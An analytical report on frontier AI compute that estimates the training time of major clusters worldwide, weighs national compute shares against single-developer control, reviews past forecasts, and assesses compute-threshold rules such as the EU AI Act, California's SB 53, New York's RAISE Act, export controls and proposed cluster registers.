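Export controls and construction delays affect how much compute a country has, but its share of the world's compute is a poor guide to whether anyone there can train a frontier model. A better guide is how long the largest cluster controlled by one developer would take to complete a frontier-size training run. When Alibaba doubled the capacity of a single site in January 2026, that time fell in China from about seven months to under four for a run as large as the biggest on public record.

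### From a machine to a model

Training a model takes a certain number of operations, and a cluster performs them at a certain rate:

training time = operations needed / (cluster speed × fraction achieved in practice)

The fraction, usually called utilisation, is below one because chips wait for data and for each other, and because parts fail. Pilz and colleagues assume an average of 40%. In March 2025 Colossus had a theoretical speed of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s, so at 40% it would have done 8 × 10^19 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 FLOP would have taken 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days.

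LineShine's 7.92 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP is a measured speed, so the 40% doesn't apply to it. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take about 146 days. Real training would be slower, because the benchmark keeps the matrix circuits busier than training a language model does. At 40% of LineShine's theoretical 16-bit speed of 11 exaflop/s, the same computation would take 263 days.

These answers depend heavily on utilisation, which is uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a range of 20–60%, based on past runs, at which Colossus would need 10 to 29 days. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume only 15–35% for Chinese developers, whose H800 chips move data more slowly. They assume even lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and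 learns from its scores. A run in 8-bit arithmetic, however, can go up to twice as fast on an H100.

A country with a slow cluster can compensate by training for longer, but only to a point. Epoch AI treats 100 days as typical for the largest recent runs and about nine months as the longest that makes economic sense. LineShine could finish a 10^26 FLOP run just within that limit. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, so growth could slow after 2027 unless developers use more chips instead.

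### The size of frontier runs in 2026

The largest training run on public record is still the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (plausible range fourfold to sixfold). On that trend, the largest run would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026 and about 5 × 10^27 by the end of the year.

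Developers have confirmed nothing of that size, and the few figures they have disclosed are much lower. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year each took less than 10^26 FLOP, often far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that these include models that advanced the frontier of capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the figure also covers the training that follows the initial pass over raw text.

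Replying to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and expects about 1.5 × 10^27 for the larger model whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. These are one person's inferences from hardware and prices, but they are compatible with the low figure for most models if a few runs are much larger.

Outside estimates of training compute are weak. Ritchie (2026) warns in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that they can be off by a factor of up to 30, and that half the models in Our World in Data's chart have no estimate. Most of the models without one are frontier models. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. That model can't then be used to test whether compute predicts ability, because the estimate is already based on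 that assumption.

The biggest training run also need not produce the best model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, developers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than the smaller GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, possibly because it lacked algorithmic improvements that rival laboratories had made. Released models may also trail the best models that laboratories have trained. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning. 机器之心 found that this record ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026.

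### Clusters with ten times the speed a run needs

Pilz and colleagues calculated the cluster speed that each large training run needed by dividing its operations by its duration and by 40%. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company clusters were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest runs needed. The speed needed grew 3.4-fold a year and the clusters' speed grew 3.0-fold, a difference that was not statistically significant.

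If the tenfold ratio still holds, it gives a second estimate of today's largest training runs. A tenth of Colossus 2, the largest AI site, can do about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 16-bit precision. That is about the size of Grok 4's training run, and a tenth of what the fivefold yearly trend predicts for the end of 2026. Anthropic's disclosure fits the lower estimate better, though a single larger undisclosed run could disprove that estimate. Grok 4 was an exception to the ratio, since its training would have occupied all of Colossus for 72 days at 40% utilisation.

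By this ratio, a country whose one large cluster is a tenth the size of the leader's, or about 150,000 H100-equivalents today, could complete a frontier-size training run. The table applies the formula to eight sites, assuming 40% utilisation and one petaflop/s per H100-equivalent.

| Site | Country | H100-equivalents | Days for 10^26 FLOP | Days for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
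| Colossus 2 | United States | 1,475,000 | 2 | 10 |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 490,000 | 6 | 30 |
| Stargate UAE, first phase (due December 2026) | UAE | 253,000 | 11 | 57 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | China | 130,000 | 22 | 111 |
| Oracle Batam | Indonesia | 84,000 | 34 | 172 |
| Sines | Portugal | 32,000 | 90 | 452 |
| LineShine | China | 11,000 | 263 | 1,315 |
| ABCI 3.0 | Japan | 6,200 | 465 | 2,326 |

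The Japanese figure comes from *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which lists ABCI 3.0, a public machine, with 6,128 H200 chips and 6.22 exaflop/s at 16 bits. Most of the other figures are Epoch AI estimates, which compare chips by their 8-bit speed, so Zhangbei could be slower at 16 bits than the table implies.

LineShine, China's fastest listed supercomputer, would need nine months to perform 10^26 FLOP. Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, which is not a scientific machine, could do the same in about three weeks, so judging China by LineShine would underestimate its computing capacity.

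A site of 150,000 H100-equivalents is less useful than one ten times larger. The owner of the larger site can train a frontier model while testing ideas for the next one, or repeat a failed run within weeks. A country with a single cluster of the minimum size has to use all of it on one run for months, and loses most of a year if there is a mistake in the training recipe.

### Why a national share predicts poorly

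A training run needs chips that one developer controls, but a country's share of compute counts everyone's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. China as a whole had about 9%, spread over Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and many others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for five American developers at that time.

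| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Even the smallest of the five had about a third as much compute as all of China. The medians add up to 6.1 million, or roughly 30% of the world's compute at the time, so a large part of the American share is compute that no frontier developer uses.

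Developers use most of their compute for work other than final training runs. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Denain and Wu calculate that the final runs for its released models took 9.6% of its spending on research compute in 2024, or about $500 million of $5 billion. If that ratio held in 2025, final runs used about 5% of OpenAI's compute, equal to some 84,000 H100s. Final runs took 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. Research chips often sit idle between experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

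Developers can also use compute in other countries, as OpenAI will at Stargate UAE. Epoch AI lists the Emirati company G42 and Anthropic as users of Lake Mariner, a large site in New York State. G42 had this access while the UAE's hosted compute was close to zero. Chinese companies have also rented chips in Southeast Asia, although the American rule of November 2026 now restricts such leases.

Companies can rent enough compute for a large run even if their home country has little. Denain and Wu estimate that 10^26 FLOP costs between $120 million and $560 million, assuming $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and a range of utilisation rates. Mistral, a Paris company and the best-known developer outside the United States and China, could pay for such a run in Portugal or Texas without changing France's share. But access to enough chips has not led to many frontier models outside those two countries.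 Other countries have about a tenth of the recorded speed of AI clusters, yet Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models in Epoch AI's database as of August 2026. Poleg counts only models with a compute estimate, so some models from other countries may be missing.

Malaysia has the opposite mismatch to France. Its largest site could repeat Grok 4's training run in a month, but no Malaysian company has released a frontier model.

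Developers can split one training run across several sites, so the size of a country's largest cluster is also a less reliable guide to whether it can train frontier models. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Google trained Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way. In Epoch AI's dated list, 15 Google sites totaled about 2.2 million H100-equivalents by August 2026, 50% more than Colossus 2, although none of them was among the world's five largest. Splitting a run helps a country only if one developer controls the sites and the links between them are fast enough.

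### How later entrants catch up

Better training methods cut the compute needed to reach a given ability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year, according to estimates cited in Epoch AI's 2025 study of model counts. A developer who wants to match a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model one year later would therefore need 9 × 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the Zhangbei site could do that in 21 to 62 days, instead of the 111 days the original run would take. Nesov similarly estimates that methods new in 2026 could cut the compute for a model like Fable 5.0 from 3 × 10^26 to about 10^26 FLOP.

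V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, shows how little compute a strong model can need. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours on H800 chips. LineShine could supply as many chip-hours in about 11 days if its processors ran the same software as well as H800s do. That is a large assumption, because Chinese developers have found it hard to train on domestic chips.

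Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments that put the leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones in mid-2026. If frontier runs grow fivefold a year, that lag corresponds to a 1.5- to 2.9-fold difference in run size, much smaller than the roughly sevenfold gap in national compute.

Chinese developers may owe part of this to copying. Denain and Wu argue that a company behind the frontier can skip much of the experimentation and spend more of its budget on final runs. MiniMax's higher ratio fits the argument, as does Anthropic's report that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. Z.ai's ratio does not fit because it is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu rightly call the evidence from three companies inconclusive.

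Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of using AI of a given ability is also falling, faster than for any earlier transformative technology. This reduces the advantage of training a model domestically, because a country without its own model can buy access or run an open one cheaply.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

| What was forecast | When | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
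| Largest AI cluster in June 2026 | 2025 | 500,000 H100-equivalents | 760,000 in late May 2026 (Meta's Prometheus) |
| Largest AI cluster in June 2027 | 2025 | 1 million | Colossus 2 passed it in 2026 |
| Colossus 2 in 2026 | November 2025 | 1.4 million | 1.475 million by late 2026 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP | May 2025 | 10 by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 | No reliable count exists |

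Pilz and colleagues made the first two forecasts by extending past growth. The one for June 2026 was a third too low, equivalent to five or six months of growth on their trend. Their power forecast was further off. They expected the leading site to need 600 MW, but New Carlisle, Amazon's site for Anthropic, had about 1.1 GW at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. They also forecast that the United States would lead in AI clusters for at least another six years. That has held so far, but it was easier to predict because the country had a 75% share.

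The forecast for Colossus 2 in Epoch AI's introduction to its data-centre hub was accurate to within about 5%. The site was already under construction, and Epoch AI based the forecast on its power supply and the chips its owner planned to install. Forecasts of this kind are less accurate further ahead. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin to manage over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, which would take roughly 4 million H100-equivalents. By mid-2026, Epoch AI's dated list projected 890,000 for the site in February 2027 and showed no later expansion. By then the expected leader for late 2027 was a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, with 3.5 million.

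The forecast of model counts is the most relevant to training, and the hardest to check. Epoch AI projected each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and run length. It assumed that other models would follow the historical pattern, with a few near the frontier and many far below it, and counted how many would exceed each compute threshold. The median forecast was 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, with 61 in a conservative scenario and 528 in an aggressive one. For the start of 2027, the conservative scenario gave about 10 models and the aggressive one about 80.

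In tests on past data, a two-year extrapolation missed the yearly number of new models by five on average, and a five-year one by 8.5. Those are good results, but the tests covered years when developers disclosed more. McCandlish's statement suggests that the median projection of 30 models by the start of 2027 is too high, since one of the leading developers released most of its 2026 models below the threshold. But compute estimates can be off by up to 30-fold, so a model recorded at 10^26 FLOP could have taken anywhere from 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The projection does not break the models down by country, so it contains no forecast for Mistral or any other developer outside the two leading countries.

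### One cluster more or less

Forecasts of rank are especially fragile. Between August 2024 and May 2026 the largest AI data centre changed seven times, according to Epoch AI's list, but was always American. In early November 2026 Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2, and a later version reversed the order. None of these changes affected which countries could train a frontier model.

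In a country with few sites, a single expansion can change which training runs are feasible. Zhangbei had 66,000 H100-equivalents in late December 2025 and 130,000 in early January. At 40% utilisation, the time it would need for a 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run fell from 219 days to 111. A forecaster would have called such a run barely feasible on one Chinese site before the expansion and feasible within an ordinary schedule after it, even though China's share of the world's compute rose by less than half a percentage point.

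Delay has the opposite effect because frontier training runs keep getting larger. If the first phase of Stargate UAE opens in December 2026, it could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 57 days. If it opens a year late with the same chips, and the largest runs grow fivefold in the meantime, a frontier run would take it 286 days, slightly over the nine-month limit.

A forecast should therefore state a run size, a range of training times, a date and who would control the chips. The next table does this for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The shorter time assumes 60% utilisation and the longer one 20%.

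| Country and site | Available from | Days for 5 × 10^26 FLOP | User of the chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China, Zhangbei | January 2026 | 74–223 | Alibaba |
| Malaysia, DayOne Nusajaya | October 2026 | 20–59 | Not public |
| UAE, Stargate first phase | December 2026 to December 2027 | 38–114 | OpenAI |
| Portugal, Sines after expansion | September 2027 or later | 21–62 | Microsoft |

Of the four countries, Malaysia is the fastest and China the slowest, but China is the only one where a domestic developer is known to control the site. The users of the sites in the UAE and Portugal are American, so the first frontier model trained in either country would probably count as American.

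The table needs updating whenever a site opens or is delayed, and the run size needs updating at least yearly. If the fivefold growth trend holds, a run that matches the frontier at the end of 2027 would take five times as many days at every site as one that matches it now. Better disclosure would narrow the ranges more than better modelling could. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute. If they also reported the operations used for each final run, which Ritchie argues companies could publish immediately, those figures would replace the least certain number in the formula.

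## What unstable shares mean for rules based on compute

Most laws on frontier models apply according to how many operations the final training run took, a number forecasters rarely know. These laws become outdated as the world's total compute grows, because more developers can reach a fixed threshold each year. A jump in one country's compute does not have this effect, since none of the laws mentions national shares. Limits on how much compute a country may have are far more exposed to sudden shifts. The United States wrote one large rule of that kind, the AI Diffusion Rule, and dropped it after four months.

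### What each rule measures

| Rule | What it measures | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Training operations | 10^25 | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Training operations | 10^26 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Training operations | 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training operations and cluster speed | 10^26 operations, or 10^20 a second | Revoked in January 2025 |
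| AI Diffusion Rule | Chips per country, and where each company keeps its chips | About 50,000 H100s for most countries | Dropped in May 2025 |
| BIS rule of November 2026 | Speed of the compute a site provides to Chinese companies | About 760 H100s | In force |

As of 27 July 2026, EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable, and so carries "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold that are equally capable. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that a model will pass it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than presumed, but if that fails, it must evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

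These duties apply to any company that places the model on the EU market, wherever the company or its chips are. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these duties, sent its first requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

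California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts compute from the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and covers a developer as soon as it starts a run intended to pass the threshold. Every such developer must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, must also publish and follow a safety framework.

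New York's RAISE Act uses the same two numbers. The text published by the New York State Senate applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and large developers must file a disclosure statement before doing any of this. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the final amendment to March 2026. An earlier bill, also published by the New York State Senate, covered a model above 10^26 only if its compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered some models made by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Lawmakers removed both provisions. Without the distillation provision, a developer far behind the frontier can copy a strong model and stay below the threshold.

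The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, as Prabhakar and colleagues note, but three serious bills were before Congress in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a similar structure in all three, with a new regulator in the Commerce Department that would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how much companies increase their models' capabilities or the "inputs" to development, which presumably include compute. The FRONTIER Act, as first introduced in July, based a developer's duties on its size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

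The public dispute over a compute threshold is about a different text, a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October, which set the threshold at 10^25. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, also set a threshold for clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives it as 10^20 operations per second, combined with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. A company that bought, built or held such a cluster had to report its location and speed. The order did not specify a numerical precision. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits and twice as many at 8 bits, so the threshold was about 100,000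 H100s at 16 bits or 50,000 at 8 bits. Oracle's site in Batam, with 84,000 H100-equivalents, is above the threshold at 8 bits and below it at 16 bits. BIS's unit, total processing performance, avoids this problem because an H100's figure is the same at both precisions.

The AI Diffusion Rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 partners could buy chips freely, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. Each remaining country could import chips with 790 million units of total processing performance between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and could double that by signing an agreement with the US government.

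Approved companies could exceed the national caps. A cloud company based in the first group of countries had to keep at least 75% of its AI compute in that group and no more than 7% in any one capped country, and an American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company based in a capped country could apply for a separate status that allowed about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

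### One new cluster under each rule

Suppose a country with almost no AI compute gains a site of 250,000 H100-equivalents, about the size of the first phase of Stargate UAE. At 40% utilisation, the site could pass the EU's threshold in 28 hours and the 10^26 threshold in under 12 days. The table shows when officials would first have to hear about it.

| Rule | First notice | Who gives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
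| AI Diffusion Rule (dropped) | Before the chips ship, if the order exceeds a cap | The chip seller |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | When a company acquires or starts building the cluster | The American company that holds it |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Before a frontier model is developed or run in New York | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| EU AI Act | Within two weeks of the developer knowing that a run will pass 10^25 | The developer, if it will sell in the EU |
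| SB 53 | At the model's release, or in a regular summary of risks from internal use | The developer |

The US government abandoned the two rules that would have given the earliest notice. The order also relied on a law that mainly applies to American companies, so an Emirati owner would probably not have had to report.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the site would have been five times the national cap, but whether BIS allowed it would have depended on the owner. An ordinary buyer could not have imported the chips, but a local company with the special status could have. An American cloud company would have had to keep the site under 7% of its total compute, which would have required at least 3.6 million H100-equivalents worldwide. The five largest American owners averaged about 2.8 million at the end of 2025. If they kept their 71% of the world total, they would average about 7 million a year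 later. The site would therefore have put an average-sized owner among them over the percentage limit in December 2025 but not in December 2026.

The effect of laws based on training operations depends on who uses the site. If OpenAI trains there, little changes, because it already has duties in the EU and California through its other models. If a local company trains a model using 10^26 operations and sells it only in the region, it has no duties in the EU or New York. SB 53's definition of a developer is not limited to California, but the state would struggle to act against a company that does no business there. If the company releases the model for anyone to download, the EU's rules apply, because the Commission counts this as placing the model on the market. The EU AI Act's exemptions for open models do not cover models with systemic risk.

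As of December 2026, American officials learn about such a site before it opens mainly through export licences. These cover only some countries, and G42 reportedly needs none until 2027. BIS does not require licences for Portugal, so the Sines site could grow from 32,000 to 470,000 H100-equivalents without crossing any of the thresholds above, unless it serves Chinese customers or a developer trains a large model there.

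### The case that volatility undermines compute governance

An alliance of today's leaders can go out of date quickly. The AI Diffusion Rule left Spain and the Netherlands uncapped but capped Portugal and Switzerland, although Switzerland owns Alps, now the tenth-fastest machine on the TOP500. Less than two years later, the largest known AI site outside the United States was in Malaysia, another capped country, and held almost ten times as much compute as the standard cap allowed. Similarly, an alliance formed in 2019 around the countries then prominent in AI clusters would have included Britain, Germany and Japan, whose shares are now marginal. Pilz and colleagues warn that country shares "may change dramatically" as chip performance and production keep growing.

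The second argument is that capacity can appear in countries without rules. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are safe. A large cluster in a country that does not monitor it breaks the first condition as soon as it opens. The largest sites in Malaysia and Indonesia together have about 570,000 H100-equivalents, and either could finish a 10^26-operation training run in five weeks or less.

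A host country also gains the ability to run models, which current rules cover even less well. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds that all of them base their thresholds on training compute and none on inference, the compute used to run a trained model. Final training runs use only a small part of a developer's compute, so a country could gain enough chips to run very large numbers of AI agents without anyone there crossing a legal threshold.

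National caps can also cause disputes over how to count compute. Sines has British-owned chips on Portuguese soil with an American user, so a treaty would have to say which country's allowance they count against. China's share of world compute at the end of 2025 was between 7.5% and 14%, depending on how many chips were smuggled in. If a treaty had limited China to 10%, neither side could have shown whether China was complying.

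A fixed cap also allows a smaller share of the world's compute as the total grows. Fifty thousand H100s were about 0.25% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. By the end of 2027, when the caps were due to expire, they would be 0.04%. A country that stayed at the cap would lose most of its share, which gives it a strong reason to ask for an exception or buy elsewhere.

### How well the replies hold up

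As written in law, model thresholds do not depend on national shares. The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold applies equally to models from Abu Dhabi and Texas, provided that they are offered in Europe. But the number of countries where a developer could pass the threshold has grown quickly. A 100-day training run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 2,900 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, which is about a fortieth of one 100-megawatt building of 2026 chips. Japan's public ABCI 3.0 could complete the run in about 47 days and LineShine in about 26.

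The same arithmetic partly supports Sacks's objection. At the rental prices that Denain and Wu used, 10^25 FLOP costs between $12 million and $56 million, which many start-ups can afford. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to exceed the EU's threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it.

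*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends the 10^26 threshold by arguing that only a few companies can afford such runs, and only once or twice a year. Runs of that size still cost at least $120 million, so the burden falls on few companies. But the threshold may now be too high for its purpose. According to Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, would not be frontier models under SB 53, although Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if a single run passed the threshold.

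Both complaints can be true, because operations are only a rough guide to what a model can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group for the state's governor, accepts this and describes thresholds as pragmatic compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Critics also doubt the measurements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the regimes it compares rely on self-reported figures from developers, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. Outside estimates are too rough to serve as a check.

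The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI compute, and its share has been steady. A stable majority helps only if the country holding it has rules, and the United States has no federal frontier law. The EU had about 5% of recorded cluster speed in 2025 but has the strictest threshold in force. Its influence comes from the size of its market, which doesn't change when a cluster opens.

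America's steadiest advantage is in supplying chips, which is a better basis for rules on chip sellers than for an alliance of host countries. But American policy has been much less stable than American market share. Since January 2025, Washington has reversed itself on both national caps and H20 sales. Even under the SAFE AI Act, most measures would not take effect for 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues. By then, world compute would be about four times larger if it kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

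New campuses usually take years to build and are visible in satellite images. The images are less likely to reveal chips added to existing buildings, as at Alibaba's Zhangbei site, or machines such as CNIS, which outsiders learned about only after it was running. They also can't show who will use the chips, and the duties in every training law depend on that.

Distributed training could weaken this reply further. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that new algorithms could let developers do frontier-scale training runs on scattered hardware, without a large data centre. There would then be no unusual building for anyone to notice. The main uncertainty here is how much efficiency such a run would lose. If the loss is large, secret runs will remain slow and expensive, and large sites will still be the ones worth monitoring.

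### Thresholds that officials can update

Updating a threshold takes regulators little effort. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do without a new law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports such powers because better training methods make any fixed number outdated. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By late July, the number had not changed. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature.

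The harder problem is deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold. If the EU wanted its threshold to mark the same position relative to the frontier as in late 2023, it would have to raise it. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year, so three years later the threshold would be about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, and no run on public record is that large. If the EU wanted to catch models as capable as those of 2023, better training methods would require lowering the threshold to between 7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The two results differ by a factor of at least 700. Most of the disagreement over whether 10^25 is too high or too low comes from people who want the threshold to serve different purposes.

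A threshold set relative to the largest run or cluster would update automatically, but unlike a fixed number, it would be volatile. Epoch AI's cluster dataset uses this kind of threshold to decide which clusters to include, and xAI's Colossus alone more than doubled it. If a law used one, companies would gain or lose duties because xAI had bought chips. They would also struggle to know before a run whether the law covered them, a problem SB 53 directs its reviewers to consider.

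### Duties on chip sellers and cloud providers

Sellers know about a cluster before it is built, so duties on them give the earliest warning. These duties also work in countries that have no AI law of their own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on taking part in a regulatory scheme.

The controls burden lawful buyers as well as those the government is worried about. For example, shipments to Southeast Asia halted after the November 2026 rule. Smugglers also evaded earlier controls on a large scale. The system depends on one government, which can change its rules before anyone has complied with them.

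Cloud providers could report very large customers at much lower cost, because they already bill by the chip-hour. A 10^26 FLOP training run at 40% utilisation takes about 70 million H100-hours, which a provider can see without looking at the customer's work. A customer could avoid being reported by splitting its work among providers. A larger gap is that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI own the clusters they train on, so a duty to report customers would miss them unless it also covered a company's own use.

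### Registers of planned clusters

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends that governments require owners to register clusters above a set speed or amount of memory. This would add little work for the owner of a large site, who already has to tell a utility how much power it needs. The main difficulty is choosing the threshold, since a high one would allow many unregistered clusters and a low one would require registering a huge number of ordinary machines.

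*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) collects thresholds from eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give numbers. The next table converts their cluster thresholds to H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision, assuming a world total of 50 million. The last column shows how many clusters just below the threshold a developer would have to combine to complete a 10^26-operation run in 100 days, if splitting the run did not reduce efficiency.

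| Threshold, with its source | H100-equivalents | Most clusters the world could have above it | Clusters needed to stay below it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^20 FLOP/s (US order of 2023; ban in Aguirre's proposal) | 100,000 | 500 | 1 |
| 10^19 (ban in Miotti's proposal) | 10,000 | 5,000 | 3 |
| 10^18 (licence or monitoring, Aguirre) | 1,000 | 50,000 | 29 |
| 10^17 (licence or monitoring, Miotti) | 100 | 500,000 | 290 |
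| 16 H100s (licence or monitoring, Scher) | 16 | 3.1 million | 1,800 |

The threshold in the 2023 order would now do little to stop a developer who wanted to avoid it, because they could use a single unregistered site of 29,000 H100-equivalents. In October 2023, the threshold of 10^20 operations per second was about twice the speed of the leading cluster on Pilz and colleagues' trend. Today a single 100-megawatt building exceeds it. A threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like the best compromise of the five. To avoid it, a developer would have to coordinate about 29 sites, which is difficult but imaginable for a government. The register would have at most 50,000 entries, and probably far fewer, because much of the world's compute sits in very large sites. It would cover scientific machines as well as commercial ones, including LineShine, at about 11,000 H100-equivalents.

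*The Closing Window* considers further defences against distributed training, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. Internet providers could also look for the data traffic that a distributed run produces, though the paper concedes that a competent adversary might disguise it. Each measure would make monitoring more intrusive.

Registers of plans are also weak because plans change, as they did at Abilene and in Abu Dhabi. Counting registered plans as existing compute would badly overstate some countries' shares. A register would need separate dates for approval, power and first operation, and penalties for owners who don't update them.

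### Agreements that new hosts can join

An agreement open to new members deals directly with volatility, because a country that suddenly gains a large cluster can join on existing terms. The AI Diffusion Rule offered a narrow version of this, letting a capped country double its allowance by aligning its policies with those of the US. But the country would have stayed in the same group, and its doubled allowance of 100,000 H100s would have been a fifth of what Malaysia's largest site now has.

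*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway lead a broader initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU backs it, but the US government opposes international regulation of this kind. Without the United States, members would have little of the world's compute and no control over the chips that new hosts want. Negotiations and inspections would also take years and need skilled staff, and the Commission already faces criticism over the resources it devotes to its own AI law.

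Small hosts have the most to gain from joining if membership brings chips. The UAE and Saudi Arabia need repeated American approvals to keep their shares of compute, so they might accept registration and inspections in return for a reliable supply of chips. The United States would have to offer that supply, and the bargain would appeal to them less if Huawei's output grew enough for buyers to turn there instead.
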